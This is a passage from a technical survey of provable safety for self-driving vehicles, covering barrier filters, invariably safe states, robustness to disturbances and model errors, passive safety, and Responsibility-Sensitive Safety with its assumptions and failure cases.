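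Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee designed a barrier for connected vehicles that is based on predicting their motion until all of them have stopped. Each vehicle's backup manoeuvre is to brake fully while steering along its route. The *backup value* is the smallest margin to other vehicles or the lane edge that would occur if all vehicles began this manoeuvre now. The filter requires the backup value after the next step to be at least (1 − λ) times its present value. The backup manoeuvre always meets this requirement, so the filter can always fall back on it. The method extends the evading-manoeuvre idea to many vehicles and to a controller that acts in discrete steps.

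Each vehicle calculates its own command, so the design also has to prevent two vehicles from using up the same free space. The vehicles broadcast their positions, speeds and routes at every step, and both vehicles in a pair calculate how much the distance between them may shrink. They divide this amount between them, with the larger share going to the vehicle approaching the other. Each then keeps its corners from moving towards the other vehicle by more than its share. The proof covers any division in which the shares add up to the total.

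The certified set consists of the states that are safe now and from which the backup manoeuvre keeps the car safe. The researchers tested the filter in simulations of a roundabout and an intersection in Germany, using learned driving software that often caused collisions, and ran each filter 60 times.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Switches to the backup per 1,000 decisions |
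|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| One step ahead, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 | – |
| Earlier backup barrier with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Backup manoeuvre whenever the plan fails the check | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| New barrier | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

With a filter that looked one step ahead, every collision followed a step in which the quadratic program had no solution. A version of the new barrier with simplified vehicle shapes had no collisions, so the short look-ahead, rather than the geometry, caused them. Switching to the backup whenever a plan fails the check is as safe as the new filter, but it uses the backup about twenty times as often. The new filter took 12.6 milliseconds per step, within the 100 milliseconds available. A version that calculated all the commands centrally became too slow at 20 vehicles.

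In another simulation, the filtered software replaced 1,264 human drivers whose trips researchers had recorded on the roundabout. The vehicles covered 115 km without a collision, and their median travel time was 10.3 s, compared with 12.0 s for the human drivers. Much of this advantage arose because every simulated vehicle had the others' routes and cooperated with them, whereas the human drivers had to guess where others were going. The filter also has no rule about right of way, so vehicles entered the roundabout in front of others that then had to brake. The ride was rougher, with a typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) about four times that of the human drivers.

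The guarantee requires all vehicles to use the filter and to communicate with perfect reliability and no delay. It also applies only at the moments when the controller acts. The vehicles keep at least 10 cm apart at each of these steps, but the theorem does not rule out a brief contact between steps. A proof for continuous motion would have to rule this out. Selvaraj and colleagues' faulty formula showed how a model that leaves out the time between steps can hide an error.

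### Plans that must end in a safe state

A filter corrects one command at a time, while a planner chooses a whole trajectory for the next few seconds and can check it before the car follows it. A short plan can be free of collisions and still end in a doomed state, just before a crash. Pek and Althoff's *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* therefore requires every plan to end in an *invariably safe set*, a set of states from which the car can remain safe indefinitely.

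The invariant can serve as such a set in car following. From the 60 m start, a plan to hold the speed for half a second causes no collision during that time, even if the car ahead brakes fully. But it may end 56.5 m behind a car that has slowed to 21 m/s, where the stopping margin is −10.9 m, so the planner must reject it. A half-second plan to brake is acceptable because it ends with a margin of at least zero. The plan can be short because the invariant guarantees safety after it ends.

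This also provides a fail-safe plan. The car follows the beginning of a verified plan while its computer looks for the next one. If the computer finds none in time, the car completes the old plan and then carries out the safe manoeuvre that must exist from that plan's final state. A failed search is therefore not dangerous in itself, provided the car can calculate that manoeuvre. Pek and Althoff show that the manoeuvre exists but leave its calculation to other methods.

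One approach defines safe states recursively, as states from which a collision-free trajectory leads to another safe state. It works backwards from states in which the car is at a standstill behind a stopped vehicle. Calculating the full set takes a lot of computation, so the approach uses a smaller one with two kinds of states. In some, the car is far enough behind the vehicle ahead to brake safely. In others, it has enough room to change lanes and will be at a safe distance from vehicles in the new lane. At high speeds, swerving usually requires less distance than braking, so a set based only on braking would exclude many safe states.

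In one urban example, the planner considered two ways to overtake a slow vehicle, each lasting 3.5 s. One plan ended at 10.3 m/s and the other at 11.1 m/s, 2.7 m further along the road. Neither plan led to a collision during the 3.5 s, but only the slower one ended in the safe set. After the faster one, the car could have hit the next vehicle if that vehicle had braked hard. Calculating the set and checking a plan took less than 0.3 milliseconds, and the time grows linearly with the number of other road users. Pek and Althoff also compared the boundary of their set with a limit beyond which no state is safe. The two differed by at most 3.1 m, so the simplification rejected few safe states in this example.

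In another example, the ego car is driving at 20 m/s when a car at 13.5 m/s cuts in 15 m ahead. With the assumed braking of 8 m/s² and reaction time of 0.3 s, the ego car would need a gap of about 20 m to stay safe by braking alone. It is still in an invariably safe state because it can swerve into the next lane, but it must start swerving within 0.15 s of the cut-in. The calculation assumes that the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is demanding even on a dry road.

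The method also works when the car has not yet decided where to go. In another example, as the car approached a T-junction, the planner calculated one safe set for driving straight on and another for turning right, and kept the car in states that belonged to both. All these sets depend on predictions of where other road users could be, which assume that those users obey certain traffic rules. If the planner drops one of these assumptions, the predicted areas grow and the safe sets shrink.

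## How much disturbance can the guarantee absorb?

Engineers call a guarantee "robust" in three different senses:

- **Robust invariance:** the car never leaves the safe set, whatever the disturbance does within a stated bound.
- **Input-to-state safety:** a disturbance may push the car out of the set, but only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as the disturbance does.
- **Attraction:** if something pushes the car out of the set, the car returns to it.

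Only robust invariance is enough by itself to rule out a collision, because a car that leaves its safe set by half a metre and then returns may have hit something while outside it.

### A crosswind in the lane

In the lane-keeping example, let a crosswind or a sloping road add a sideways acceleration d, which never exceeds D in either direction:

e′ = s,  s′ = −e − 2s + d.

The earlier function V = 1.5e² + es + 0.5s² now changes at the rate

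V′ = −(e² + s²) + (e + s)d.

Let r = √(e² + s²), the distance of the state from the target on a graph of e against s. Since e + s is never larger than √2 r in either direction,

V′ ≤ −r² + √2 rD = −r(r − √2 D).

V therefore falls whenever r is greater than √2 D. Nearer the target the wind may make V rise, which is harmless as long as V does not rise on the boundary of the lane set (V ≤ 0.5625). V is never more than 1.71r², so r is at least √(0.5625/1.71) ≈ 0.574 everywhere on that boundary. The set is robustly invariant if √2 D is no larger than 0.574, which allows disturbances of up to about 0.41 m/s². Gravity pulls a car sideways about this hard on a road that tilts by 4%.

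The true limit is higher than the proven one. A steady push of d m/s² moves the car d metres off the centre line, where the steering balances the push. Because the steering is heavily damped, a push that varies but never exceeds d m/s² moves a car that starts on the centre line no further than that. Such a car stays in its lane for any disturbance up to 0.75 m/s², so the proof covers little more than half of what the car can withstand. More careful algebra would barely raise the proven limit, because this set stops being invariant at about 0.42 m/s², and a much better result would need a different set.

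### When does a set have strength in reserve?

In *Lyapunov-like Descriptions of Strong Forward Invariance for Differential Inclusions*, Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel treat invariance under disturbances in general terms. For each state x, the set F(x) contains every velocity that the permitted disturbances could cause, so the system satisfies x′ ∈ F(x). A set K is *strongly forward invariant* if every motion that starts in K stays there, and weakly forward invariant if at least one motion from each starting point in K does. Weak invariance cannot guarantee safety around another driver, whose actions may cause a motion that leaves K.

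Their sufficient condition uses a function V that is zero on the boundary of K and positive just outside. Outside K, near the boundary, it must satisfy

V′ ≤ λV for every velocity in F(x),

where λ is a constant. V may even grow, because a quantity that grows no faster than in proportion to itself can never get away from zero.

The condition covers points outside K because checking the boundary alone can miss solutions that leave K. Suppose x′ = √x when x is positive and x′ = 0 otherwise, and let K contain zero and all negative numbers. The velocity is zero everywhere in K, so Nagumo's condition holds at the boundary. But x = t²/4 also solves the equation, and it starts at zero and leaves K, so no function V satisfies the condition for this system.

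Goebel and colleagues also prove a converse. If K is closed and bounded, and F meets some mild technical conditions, K is strongly forward invariant exactly when such a function exists near it. Any such K also tolerates some extra disturbance, provided that disturbance shrinks to zero at K. For K to tolerate an extra disturbance that does not shrink to zero, when its boundary is smooth, every permitted velocity on the boundary must point inwards with at least some minimum speed.

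This explains why the two examples behave so differently. In lane keeping without wind, V falls at a rate of at least 0.33 per second everywhere on the boundary, and the wind has to use up that reserve first. In car following, the stopping margin h stays exactly constant while both cars brake at their assumed limits. The state slides along the boundary with nothing in reserve. (The car-following set is unbounded and has corners, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the rate of change of h leads to the same conclusion.)

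### Brakes weaker than assumed

Suppose the ego car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² assumed in the proof. Stopping from 30 m/s then takes 30²/8 = 112.5 m, not 90 m. At the example's starting speeds, the proof allowed a gap of 55.9 m to the car ahead if the ego car braked at once. With the weaker brakes, the gap would need to be 78.4 m. If the gap is only 55.9 m and the car ahead brakes as hard as the model allows, the ego car reaches the 5 m limit after about 4.1 s, still moving at 13.4 m/s (48 km/h).

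Smaller errors also cause collisions:

| Actual braking | Extra stopping distance | Speed at the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 0 m | no collision |
| 4.95 m/s² | 0.9 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 4.5 m/s² | 10 m | 9.5 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 22.5 m | 13.4 m/s |

The extra distance is roughly proportional to the error, but the collision speed depends on the square root of the error. If the brakes fall short by 1%, the car collides at a tenth of its original speed. The theorem remains true in every row because it only covers cars whose brakes deliver 5 m/s². The guarantee therefore depends on the worst-case constants being right, which the proof checker does not verify.

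### Limiting how far the car can stray

*Input-to-state stability*, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, describes a system whose errors stay in proportion, in a loose sense, to the disturbances. If x is the state measured from the target, the definition requires

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |d|).

The first term is the effect of the starting error, which fades with time. The second is zero without a disturbance and increases with the disturbance's size. The bound holds if there is a Lyapunov function that decreases whenever the state's distance from the target exceeds some increasing function of the disturbance's size. The Lyapunov function in the lane-keeping calculation meets this condition, with √2 D as the threshold distance.

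It also gives numbers. Since √2 rD is never more than r²/2 + D², we have V′ ≤ −0.29V + D², and therefore

|e(t)| ≤ √V(0) · exp(−0.146t) + 1.85D.

With gusts of up to 0.1 m/s², the car eventually stays within about 18.5 cm of the centre line. With gusts of 1 m/s², the formula still holds, but its limit of 1.85 m is far outside the lane, so input-to-state stability alone does not guarantee safety.

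Input-to-state safety applies the same idea to a safe set. It requires that, for every disturbance size δ, some larger set is invariant, and that this larger set shrinks back to the original one as δ goes to zero. Barriers provide it readily. Suppose a filter enforces h′ ≥ −γh in the model, but the disturbance can reduce h′ by up to δ. In reality the car then satisfies only

h′ ≥ −γh − δ.

If h fell below −δ/γ, the right-hand side would be positive and h would rise. The car can therefore leave the set by at most δ/γ. An engineer who knows δ in advance can make the filter enforce h′ ≥ −γh + δ, which restores robust invariance. This works only if the brakes and steering can meet the stricter condition, which they cannot do in car following at the boundary.

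*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) works through such a case for cruise control on a road whose slope the controller does not know. The barrier is h = D − 1.8v, where D is now the distance to the car ahead and v is the following car's speed, so h ≥ 0 means a time gap of at least 1.8 s. A slope of up to 10% changes the acceleration by up to 0.98 m/s² and so reduces h′ by up to 1.77 m/s. With γ = 5 per second, the car can come at most 35.3 cm closer than the rule allows. In the paper's simulation, h stayed above −35.25 cm, so the bound appears to be almost exact.

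A larger γ would shrink the bound further, but it led to harder braking in the simulations, and the analysis doesn't limit how hard the car can brake. The control period also limits γ. A controller that acts every half second should keep γ at 2 or below, and the car could then come 88 cm too close.

### Returning to the set

Xu and colleagues use a Lyapunov function to explain the recovery property that Ames and colleagues describe. The function is zero inside the safe set and equal to −h outside, so it falls as h rises back towards zero. The whole safe set, rather than a single state, is asymptotically stable if h′ ≥ −γh holds both inside the set and in a region around it.

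If the disturbance vanishes as the car approaches the set from outside, the car still returns to the set. If the disturbance persists but is small enough, the car returns to a slightly larger set, whose size increases with the disturbance. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) reaches the same conclusions for barriers that must be differentiated more than once.

Some early barrier functions grew to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. Xu and colleagues note that these functions cannot bring a system back into the set after it leaves, because they have no values beyond the boundary and the command they require becomes infinite at the boundary. A function that passes through zero at the boundary has values both inside and outside the set.

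### A truck that brakes late

In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested these ideas on a full-sized truck tractor without a trailer. The truck followed a car at 16 m/s, and then the car braked hard. To make the runs comparable, they sent the truck a recording of the car's motion. The barrier was the distance to the car minus a required distance that depends on both vehicles' speeds.

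An ordinary barrier filter kept the required distance in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the real truck. The truck's engine and brakes responded late, so its acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². The researchers treated this difference as a disturbance and assumed a bound of 4.5 m/s². At 16 m/s, an error of that size reduces h′ by about 7 m/s, which is δ. Since the ordinary filter had γ = 0.1 per second, the bound δ/γ is about 70 m, too large to be a useful guarantee.

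Their improved filter enforces

h′ ≥ −γh + g²/ε,

where g measures how strongly the truck's acceleration affects h′, and ε is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If the acceleration error is at most δ, it reduces h′ by at most gδ. Because g²/ε − gδ is never below −εδ²/4, the margin h never falls below −εδ²/(4γ) if it starts above that value. The filter doesn't need to know δ, although the guarantee depends on it.

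A small constant ε makes the truck cautious at all times. Alan and colleagues therefore also let ε grow with h, so that the extra caution applies mainly near the boundary. They ran each setting three times. The last column shows how far beyond the intended 25 m the truck stayed behind the car before the braking began.

| ε | Guaranteed lowest h | Lowest h in the tests | Extra following distance |
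|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.8 exp(0.25h) | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.5 exp(0.4h) | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 exp(0.5h) | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

Letting ε vary gave a much stronger guarantee for about the same following distance. But the setting with the strongest guarantee, in the last row, also failed the test, so the theoretical bound is a poor guide to which setting works best. None of the guarantees rules out a collision. The required distance at a standstill is only 2 m, so a margin of −3.8 m would still permit contact. The evidence that the truck stays clear of the car comes from the test runs, which all used the same braking profile. The 4.5 m/s² bound also comes from test data, and a heavier load or worn brakes could push the disturbance above it. Errors in the measured distance and speed can also distort the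 command, a problem that *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) addresses.

### What larger margins cost

The obvious way to allow for uncertain brakes is to assume weaker ones, but this requires longer following distances or lower speeds. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s and the one behind may hold its speed for the next half second. If its assumed braking is 5 m/s², it must stay 5 + 15 + 90 − 56.25 = 53.75 m behind. At 4 m/s², it must stay 76.25 m behind. If every car in a lane kept the longer distance, the lane's capacity would drop from about 2,000 cars per hour to about 1,400. Alternatively, the cars could keep the shorter distance by slowing to 24 m/s.

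In a detailed truck simulation for *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), a stricter constant setting preserved the required distance during hard braking but also made the truck keep a longer gap at constant speed. According to the paper, the longer gap would probably lead other vehicles to cut in. A cut-in immediately shortens the gap, so some of the extra margin would be lost in dense traffic.

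Assuming 5 m/s² on dry roads and 4 m/s² on wet ones could avoid part of this penalty, but the proof would then also depend on the car detecting a wet road before it needs to brake.

### Choosing the steering for the worst disturbance

The limit of 0.41 m/s² applies to one steering rule and one set. A *robust controlled invariant set*, like those Chou and colleagues used to choose difficult tests, requires only that some controller can keep the car inside it under every permitted disturbance.

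For lane keeping the largest such set can be worked out by hand. Let the steering produce up to 2.25 m/s² of sideways acceleration in either direction, and let the disturbance be at most D. In the worst case the car can count on only 2.25 − D to stop its sideways motion. If it drifts outwards at speed s, it must therefore have at least

s²/(2(2.25 − D)) metres

left before the edge of the lane. With D = 0.41 m/s², a car on the centre line may drift at up to 1.66 m/s, compared with 1.06 m/s in the set for the fixed steering rule. Some controller can keep the car in its lane for any D below 2.25 m/s², more than five times the limit that V established. However, that controller may have to steer as hard as it can at the last moment, which is a poor way to drive.

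Most systems are too complicated for such a formula. For a system that moves in discrete steps, the standard algorithm starts with the set of all safe states. In each round, it removes every state from which no single command keeps the next state in the set under every disturbance. It stops when a round removes nothing. The set can become more complicated to describe with each round, and the algorithm may never finish.

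*A mithrilian approach to safety and robustness of autonomous cyber-physical systems* (Anevlavis, 2022) avoids the repetition for linear systems in discrete time. Its method writes down, in a single step, inequalities that combine a state with a finite sequence of commands. A vehicle checks whether its current state is safe by looking for a command sequence that satisfies them. The method scales well, although the timing tests covered systems with up to 200 state variables without disturbances and only up to 20 with them. It is also complete without disturbances, meaning it finds an invariant set if one exists, but Anevlavis proves only a weaker form of completeness with disturbances.

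### Disturbances described by probabilities

Gusts have no known maximum, so any value of D is a choice. Suppose the chance of meeting a gust stronger than 0.41 m/s² is one in 10,000 for each hour of driving. A single car would rarely meet one, but a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet ten a day on average. Most of these gusts would do no harm, because the car can withstand more than the proof using V shows, but the theorem would not apply to any of them.

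A proof can also use the probabilities directly. Let the sideways pushes in lane keeping be purely random from one moment to the next, and strong enough to give a typical offset of 5 cm. The expected value of V then rises by at most 0.005 per second. For a car that starts on the centre line with no sideways motion, a standard inequality limits the probability that V reaches 0.5625 within T seconds to

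0.005T/0.5625.

This is about 9% for ten seconds, and after two minutes the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. A better function would give much smaller probabilities, but it could not restore the guarantee for unlimited time. Random pushes of this kind have no maximum size, so a car that drove forever would eventually leave its lane. The guarantee can therefore only limit the probability that the car leaves its lane during a drive of a given length. That limit also depends on the assumed distribution of gusts, which is hardest to estimate for the rare, strong ones that matter most.

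## What must be assumed about other road users?

No controller can avoid every collision if other road users may do anything. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a busy motorway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car cannot avoid the collision. Every motorway with more than two lanes leads to this situation, so a car can avoid it only by not driving at all.

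Under the definition of robust safety, engineers can either shrink the set U of unsafe states, so that the proof rules out only some collisions, or shrink the set D of disturbances, so that the proof covers only some of what other people might do.

### Guaranteeing less

Thierry Fraichard, a roboticist at the French research institute Inria, argues in *ERCIM News* for a guarantee that rules out only some collisions, under the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." A cautious planner could work out every position that each road user might reach and keep the car out of all of them, but these areas grow with time. Someone who can move at 10 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a circle 60 m across after three seconds. Before long the circles cover the whole road and no safe path remains. Planners can use probabilities instead, as most self-driving vehicles did when Fraichard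 wrote, but this can only reduce the risk of a collision.

A weaker guarantee is that the car will be at rest if a collision happens. A car can provide this even with a limited view and without knowing what others will do next. If everyone provided it, nobody would collide.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved this property and two related ones in KeYmaera X, for wheeled robots that drive forwards along curves:

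- **Static safety:** the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
- **Passive safety:** the robot never touches any obstacle while it is moving, although something may run into it after it has stopped.
- **Passive friendly safety:** the robot also leaves moving obstacles enough room to stop before they reach it.

The proofs assume very little about moving obstacles. An obstacle may change its speed and direction instantly, as long as it never exceeds a known top speed V. Let the robot drive at speed s, with guaranteed braking b, greatest acceleration A and control period ε. Before it accelerates fully for one period, static safety requires a distance to the nearest obstacle of more than

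s²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs).

Passive safety adds V(s/b + (A/b + 1)ε), the distance the obstacle can travel before the robot stops. Passive friendly safety adds a further V²/(2b_o) + τV, the stopping distance of an obstacle that brakes at b_o after a reaction time τ.

The table applies these formulas to a car travelling at 10 m/s, with the same braking, acceleration and control period as in the car-following example. The other vehicle has a top speed of 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and reacts within one second.

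| Guarantee | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Static safety | 17.4 m |
| Passive safety | 44.4 m |
| Passive friendly safety | 64.4 m |

Passive safety alone would allow a car to stop so close in front of a lorry that the lorry could not stop in time. Passive friendly safety requires the car to leave the lorry enough room to stop, although the lorry driver still has to brake.

These guarantees suit robots in corridors better than cars on roads. When the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, one of the robots that Mitsch and colleagues consider may drive at 1.48 m/s if the obstacles are stationary, but only at 0.77 m/s if they can move at up to 1 m/s. In a street, a car with the example's brakes and control period could hold a speed of only 1 m/s if a pedestrian who could move at 2 m/s stood 2 m away. On the motorway, at the example's starting speeds, passive safety would require 279 m of clear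 road before the car could accelerate, because the model allows the car ahead to turn round instantly and come back at 25 m/s.

Passive safety also requires a robot to stop when something comes close behind it, even if driving on would take it out of danger. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a variant, *passive orientation safety*, in which the robot is responsible only for obstacles it can see, provided it can stop within the area it has observed. This is closer to how drivers treat the car behind them.

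Guaranteeing progress requires its own assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a robot can get across an intersection, but only if the obstacle on the other road always moves at some minimum speed or faster. Otherwise the obstacle could stop in the intersection and block it forever.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) limits which behaviour by other road users a proof has to cover. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, based it on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. A driver who prepared for everything could not drive at all, so RSS specifies what is reasonable to expect.

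Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses five informal driving rules mathematically. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should take care where their view is limited, and they must avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another.

For a car that follows another, the safe distance is

d_min = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

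or zero if this is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the ego car and the car ahead, ρ is the ego car's response time and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The ego car can always brake at b, and the car ahead never brakes harder than B. With the example's numbers,

d_min = 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 39.06 = 72.3 m.

This distance is the clear road between the bumpers. It agrees with the invariant derived earlier, which required 77.3 m before the car could accelerate fully, because the 77.3 m is measured between the cars' position points, which are 5 m apart when the cars touch.

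When the distance falls below d_min, the car must carry out a *proper response*. It may accelerate at a rate of up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the distance is still unsafe, it must remain stopped.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that such a car never hits the car ahead. The proof starts from any moment when the distance is safe. If the distance stays safe, the cars cannot collide, because it would have to become unsafe before reaching zero. If it becomes unsafe, the car begins the proper response, and d_min is by definition long enough for that response to end without contact. The car then either returns to a safe distance, where the same argument applies again, or stops and waits.

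The distance may drop below d_min during the response, so the condition "at least d_min apart" is not an inductive invariant on its own. The invariant must also include the states a car passes through while responding properly. As before, the proof relies on an assumption about the two cars' brakes, here that b is smaller than B.

RSS defines a safe sideways distance similarly, allowing for both cars to accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways. Two cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions, so the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car was closing in on another from behind, the rear car must brake, and if two cars were side by side and drifting together, both must stop drifting. A car that fails to respond properly before a collision is responsible for it.

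A car applies the rules to each neighbour separately. For each one, the rules may set an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest limit. These limits never conflict, because a car can always brake harder. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, that rule could conflict with the rule to brake for the car ahead. Loos and colleagues had to resolve a similar conflict for cars that merge on both sides of a third.

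The main theorem is that if all road users follow the rules, no collisions occur.

### What happens when an assumption fails?

The formula assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than B = 8 m/s². If that car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops 7.8 m earlier than the formula assumed. An ego car that had exactly the required 72.3 m and accelerated for the full half-second response time then hits it at 8.8 m/s. A pile-up is worse, because a car that runs into an obstacle stops more abruptly than any brakes could stop it. The limit also requires the car in front not to brake harder than B while another car is too close behind.

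The half-second response time has to cover everything from the first change in the traffic to the moment the brakes take hold. If the car takes a full second to respond and keeps accelerating, it needs 22 m more and hits the stopped car at 14.8 m/s. Human drivers react more slowly than computers, so RSS allows a longer response time for them.

**Pedestrians.** On a residential street, RSS gives pedestrians priority, and cars must allow for the possibility that a stationary pedestrian may set off in any direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that this person accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate, covering 50 cm in total. The car must therefore be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the pedestrian. This is far less restrictive than passive safety, because RSS assumes that the pedestrian will also try to stop.

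On a fast road, cars have priority and may assume that people stay on the pavement. Suppose someone steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With the example's brakes and response time, the car hits them at about 28 km/h. Under RSS the car is not responsible, because the pedestrian entered the road when the car was too close to stop. The theorem therefore still holds, even though the pedestrian is hit.

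Under RSS, a car may assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed, because it could never join a main road if it had to allow for a vehicle approaching at any speed behind every building. It may also assume that a child behind a parked car will not run out suddenly. The car must still allow for slower movements from behind the obstruction.

RSS also lets a car assume that the vehicle ahead keeps a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Suppose the ego car follows another at 30 m/s, with the required 55 m between them, and the car ahead swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The ego car now has about 60 m and needs 105 m to stop, even if it does not accelerate first. Unless it can also swerve, it hits the stationary vehicle at 21 m/s. The driver who swerved broke a rule but was not in the collision, and the two vehicles that collided may not have broken any.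 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear here.

If another driver breaks the rules by failing to respond properly, the car must predict that the driver will carry on as before and look for an evasive manoeuvre. This means braking or swerving in a way that leads back to a safe state without breaking the car's duties to anyone else. Such a manoeuvre may not exist, for example if a slow car cuts in so closely that braking can't prevent a collision and the next lane is full.

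Maierhofer and colleagues found that such failures are common. A theorem that assumes everyone complies is useful for checking that the rules are consistent, but it is little help in predicting how often a car that follows them will crash on a real motorway.

### Traffic flow and safety margins

The safe distance depends heavily on its parameters. The table shows how it changes for two cars travelling at 30 m/s when one parameter at a time differs from the example. It also gives the number of cars per hour that a lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly this distance.

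| Parameters | Clear distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Example's values | 55.1 m | 1,800 |
| Car ahead may brake at 10 m/s² | 66.4 m | 1,500 |
| Car ahead may stop instantly | 111.4 m | 930 |
| Response time of 1 s | 77.2 m | 1,300 |
| Own braking of 7 m/s² | 27.6 m | 3,300 |

Leaving enough distance to stop for a pile-up ahead would cut a lane's traffic by almost half. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this extreme because it would prevent normal driving. They note that drivers at 30 m/s commonly leave much less than even 45 m. The distance in the last row is safe only if the brakes deliver 7 m/s² in all the conditions in which the car drives.

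"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposes that regulators set the assumed limits on braking and acceleration, possibly with different values for wet roads, ice and snow. Manufacturers need to use compatible limits. If one manufacturer's cars assume that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s² and another's brake at up to 10 m/s², the cars can collide even if each follows its own version of RSS.

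### Formal checks and extensions

The 2017 proofs are ordinary mathematical arguments that were not checked by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in differential dynamic logic and uses KeYmaera X to prove the rules for following and braking safe and optimal, though the proof does not cover sideways movement. It also converts the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Engineers can run this code in a simulator before they have a proof, and any collision they find then points to a fault in the formal model.

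*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS states its rules as equations of motion rather than in a logic, which makes it hard to work out what they imply. It rewrites them in deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, so that cars are obliged to avoid aggressive driving but permitted to drive assertively. Because the rewritten rules omit the equations of motion, conclusions drawn from them do not depend on the type of car, but the rules cannot replace a proof that the car stops in time.

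RSS also does not ensure that a car reaches its goal, even though it prevents collisions. Suppose a car develops a fault and has to cross a busy lane to stop on the hard shoulder. It could obey RSS by braking whenever another vehicle came close, and end up stationary in its original lane. Ichiro Hasuo and colleagues developed *goal-aware RSS* for such cases. They divide the task into smaller manoeuvres, such as adjusting the speed, changing lanes and stopping. For each one, they derive conditions under which the car can complete it safely and be ready to start the next. A program logic then combines these into a condition for the whole task, which the car can check before starting.

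Other researchers have extended RSS to swerving and to uncertain perception, or calibrated its parameters against recorded human driving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites examples of each.

### Do such rules make provably safe driving feasible?

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, David Manheim argues that mathematical proofs of safety can be of practical use in driving. He is responding to critics of "provably safe AI", the idea of building AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, who doubt that proofs can be useful in the physical world and among unpredictable people. He limits his claim to narrow, well-defined tasks like driving.

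His design begins with a verified kernel, the core of the operating system, in which errors such as deadlocks are impossible. Verified code running on the kernel blocks any action that RSS does not allow, so a neural network can do the driving. Engineers then estimate how often the sensors fail, using the same methods as for other hardware. Together, these steps would give an upper limit on the probability that the car causes a crash.

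Manheim accepts the objection that nobody can prove a model of the physical world to be correct, and says that any safety guarantee based on such a model is conditional. The proof assumes Newtonian physics and shows that the car will not crash if that assumption holds.

Another objection is that other people break the rules. He answers that we call people safe drivers even though someone else could crash into them, so a safe car is one that does not cause harm. In the original post, he claimed that if others obeyed the rules, the cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Later edits changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out away from a crossing, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes. These corrections turn a claim about how often cars crash into one about who is to blame.

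Attackers are a harder problem. They could hide a stop sign, or exploit the car's cautious rules to force it off the road. Manheim replies that such acts are already crimes, and that we do not blame human drivers when someone removes a stop sign. This is a reasonable defence of his definition of safety, but a car could still drive into the intersection when the sign is hidden, even though hiding it is a crime.

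He seems right in his narrow claim that a precise, provable standard of responsible driving exists and that a computer can enforce it. But the post outlines a design and doesn't calculate the resulting probability of a crash. That probability would depend mostly on the sensors and would exclude crashes that someone else causes.

### Proofs that rely on the duties of others

In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) build the duties of other drivers into each car's proof. Their earlier design, *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a central program to allocate free space to every vehicle. The newer design has no coordinator, so each car works out its own free space from the traffic rules and what it can see.

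The result is an *assume-guarantee* contract. It assumes that nearby road users obey the traffic rules, and guarantees that the car drives safely within its own space. The reasoning avoids circularity for the same reason as the contract between lane keeping and cruise control.

To avoid a separate proof for every traffic scene, Bozga and Sifakis reduce driving to three situations:

- On an open road, the car has to deal only with obstacles ahead on its route.
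- When it merges, it must give way to vehicles on the road it is joining.
- When it crosses a junction, it must follow the signs or traffic lights.

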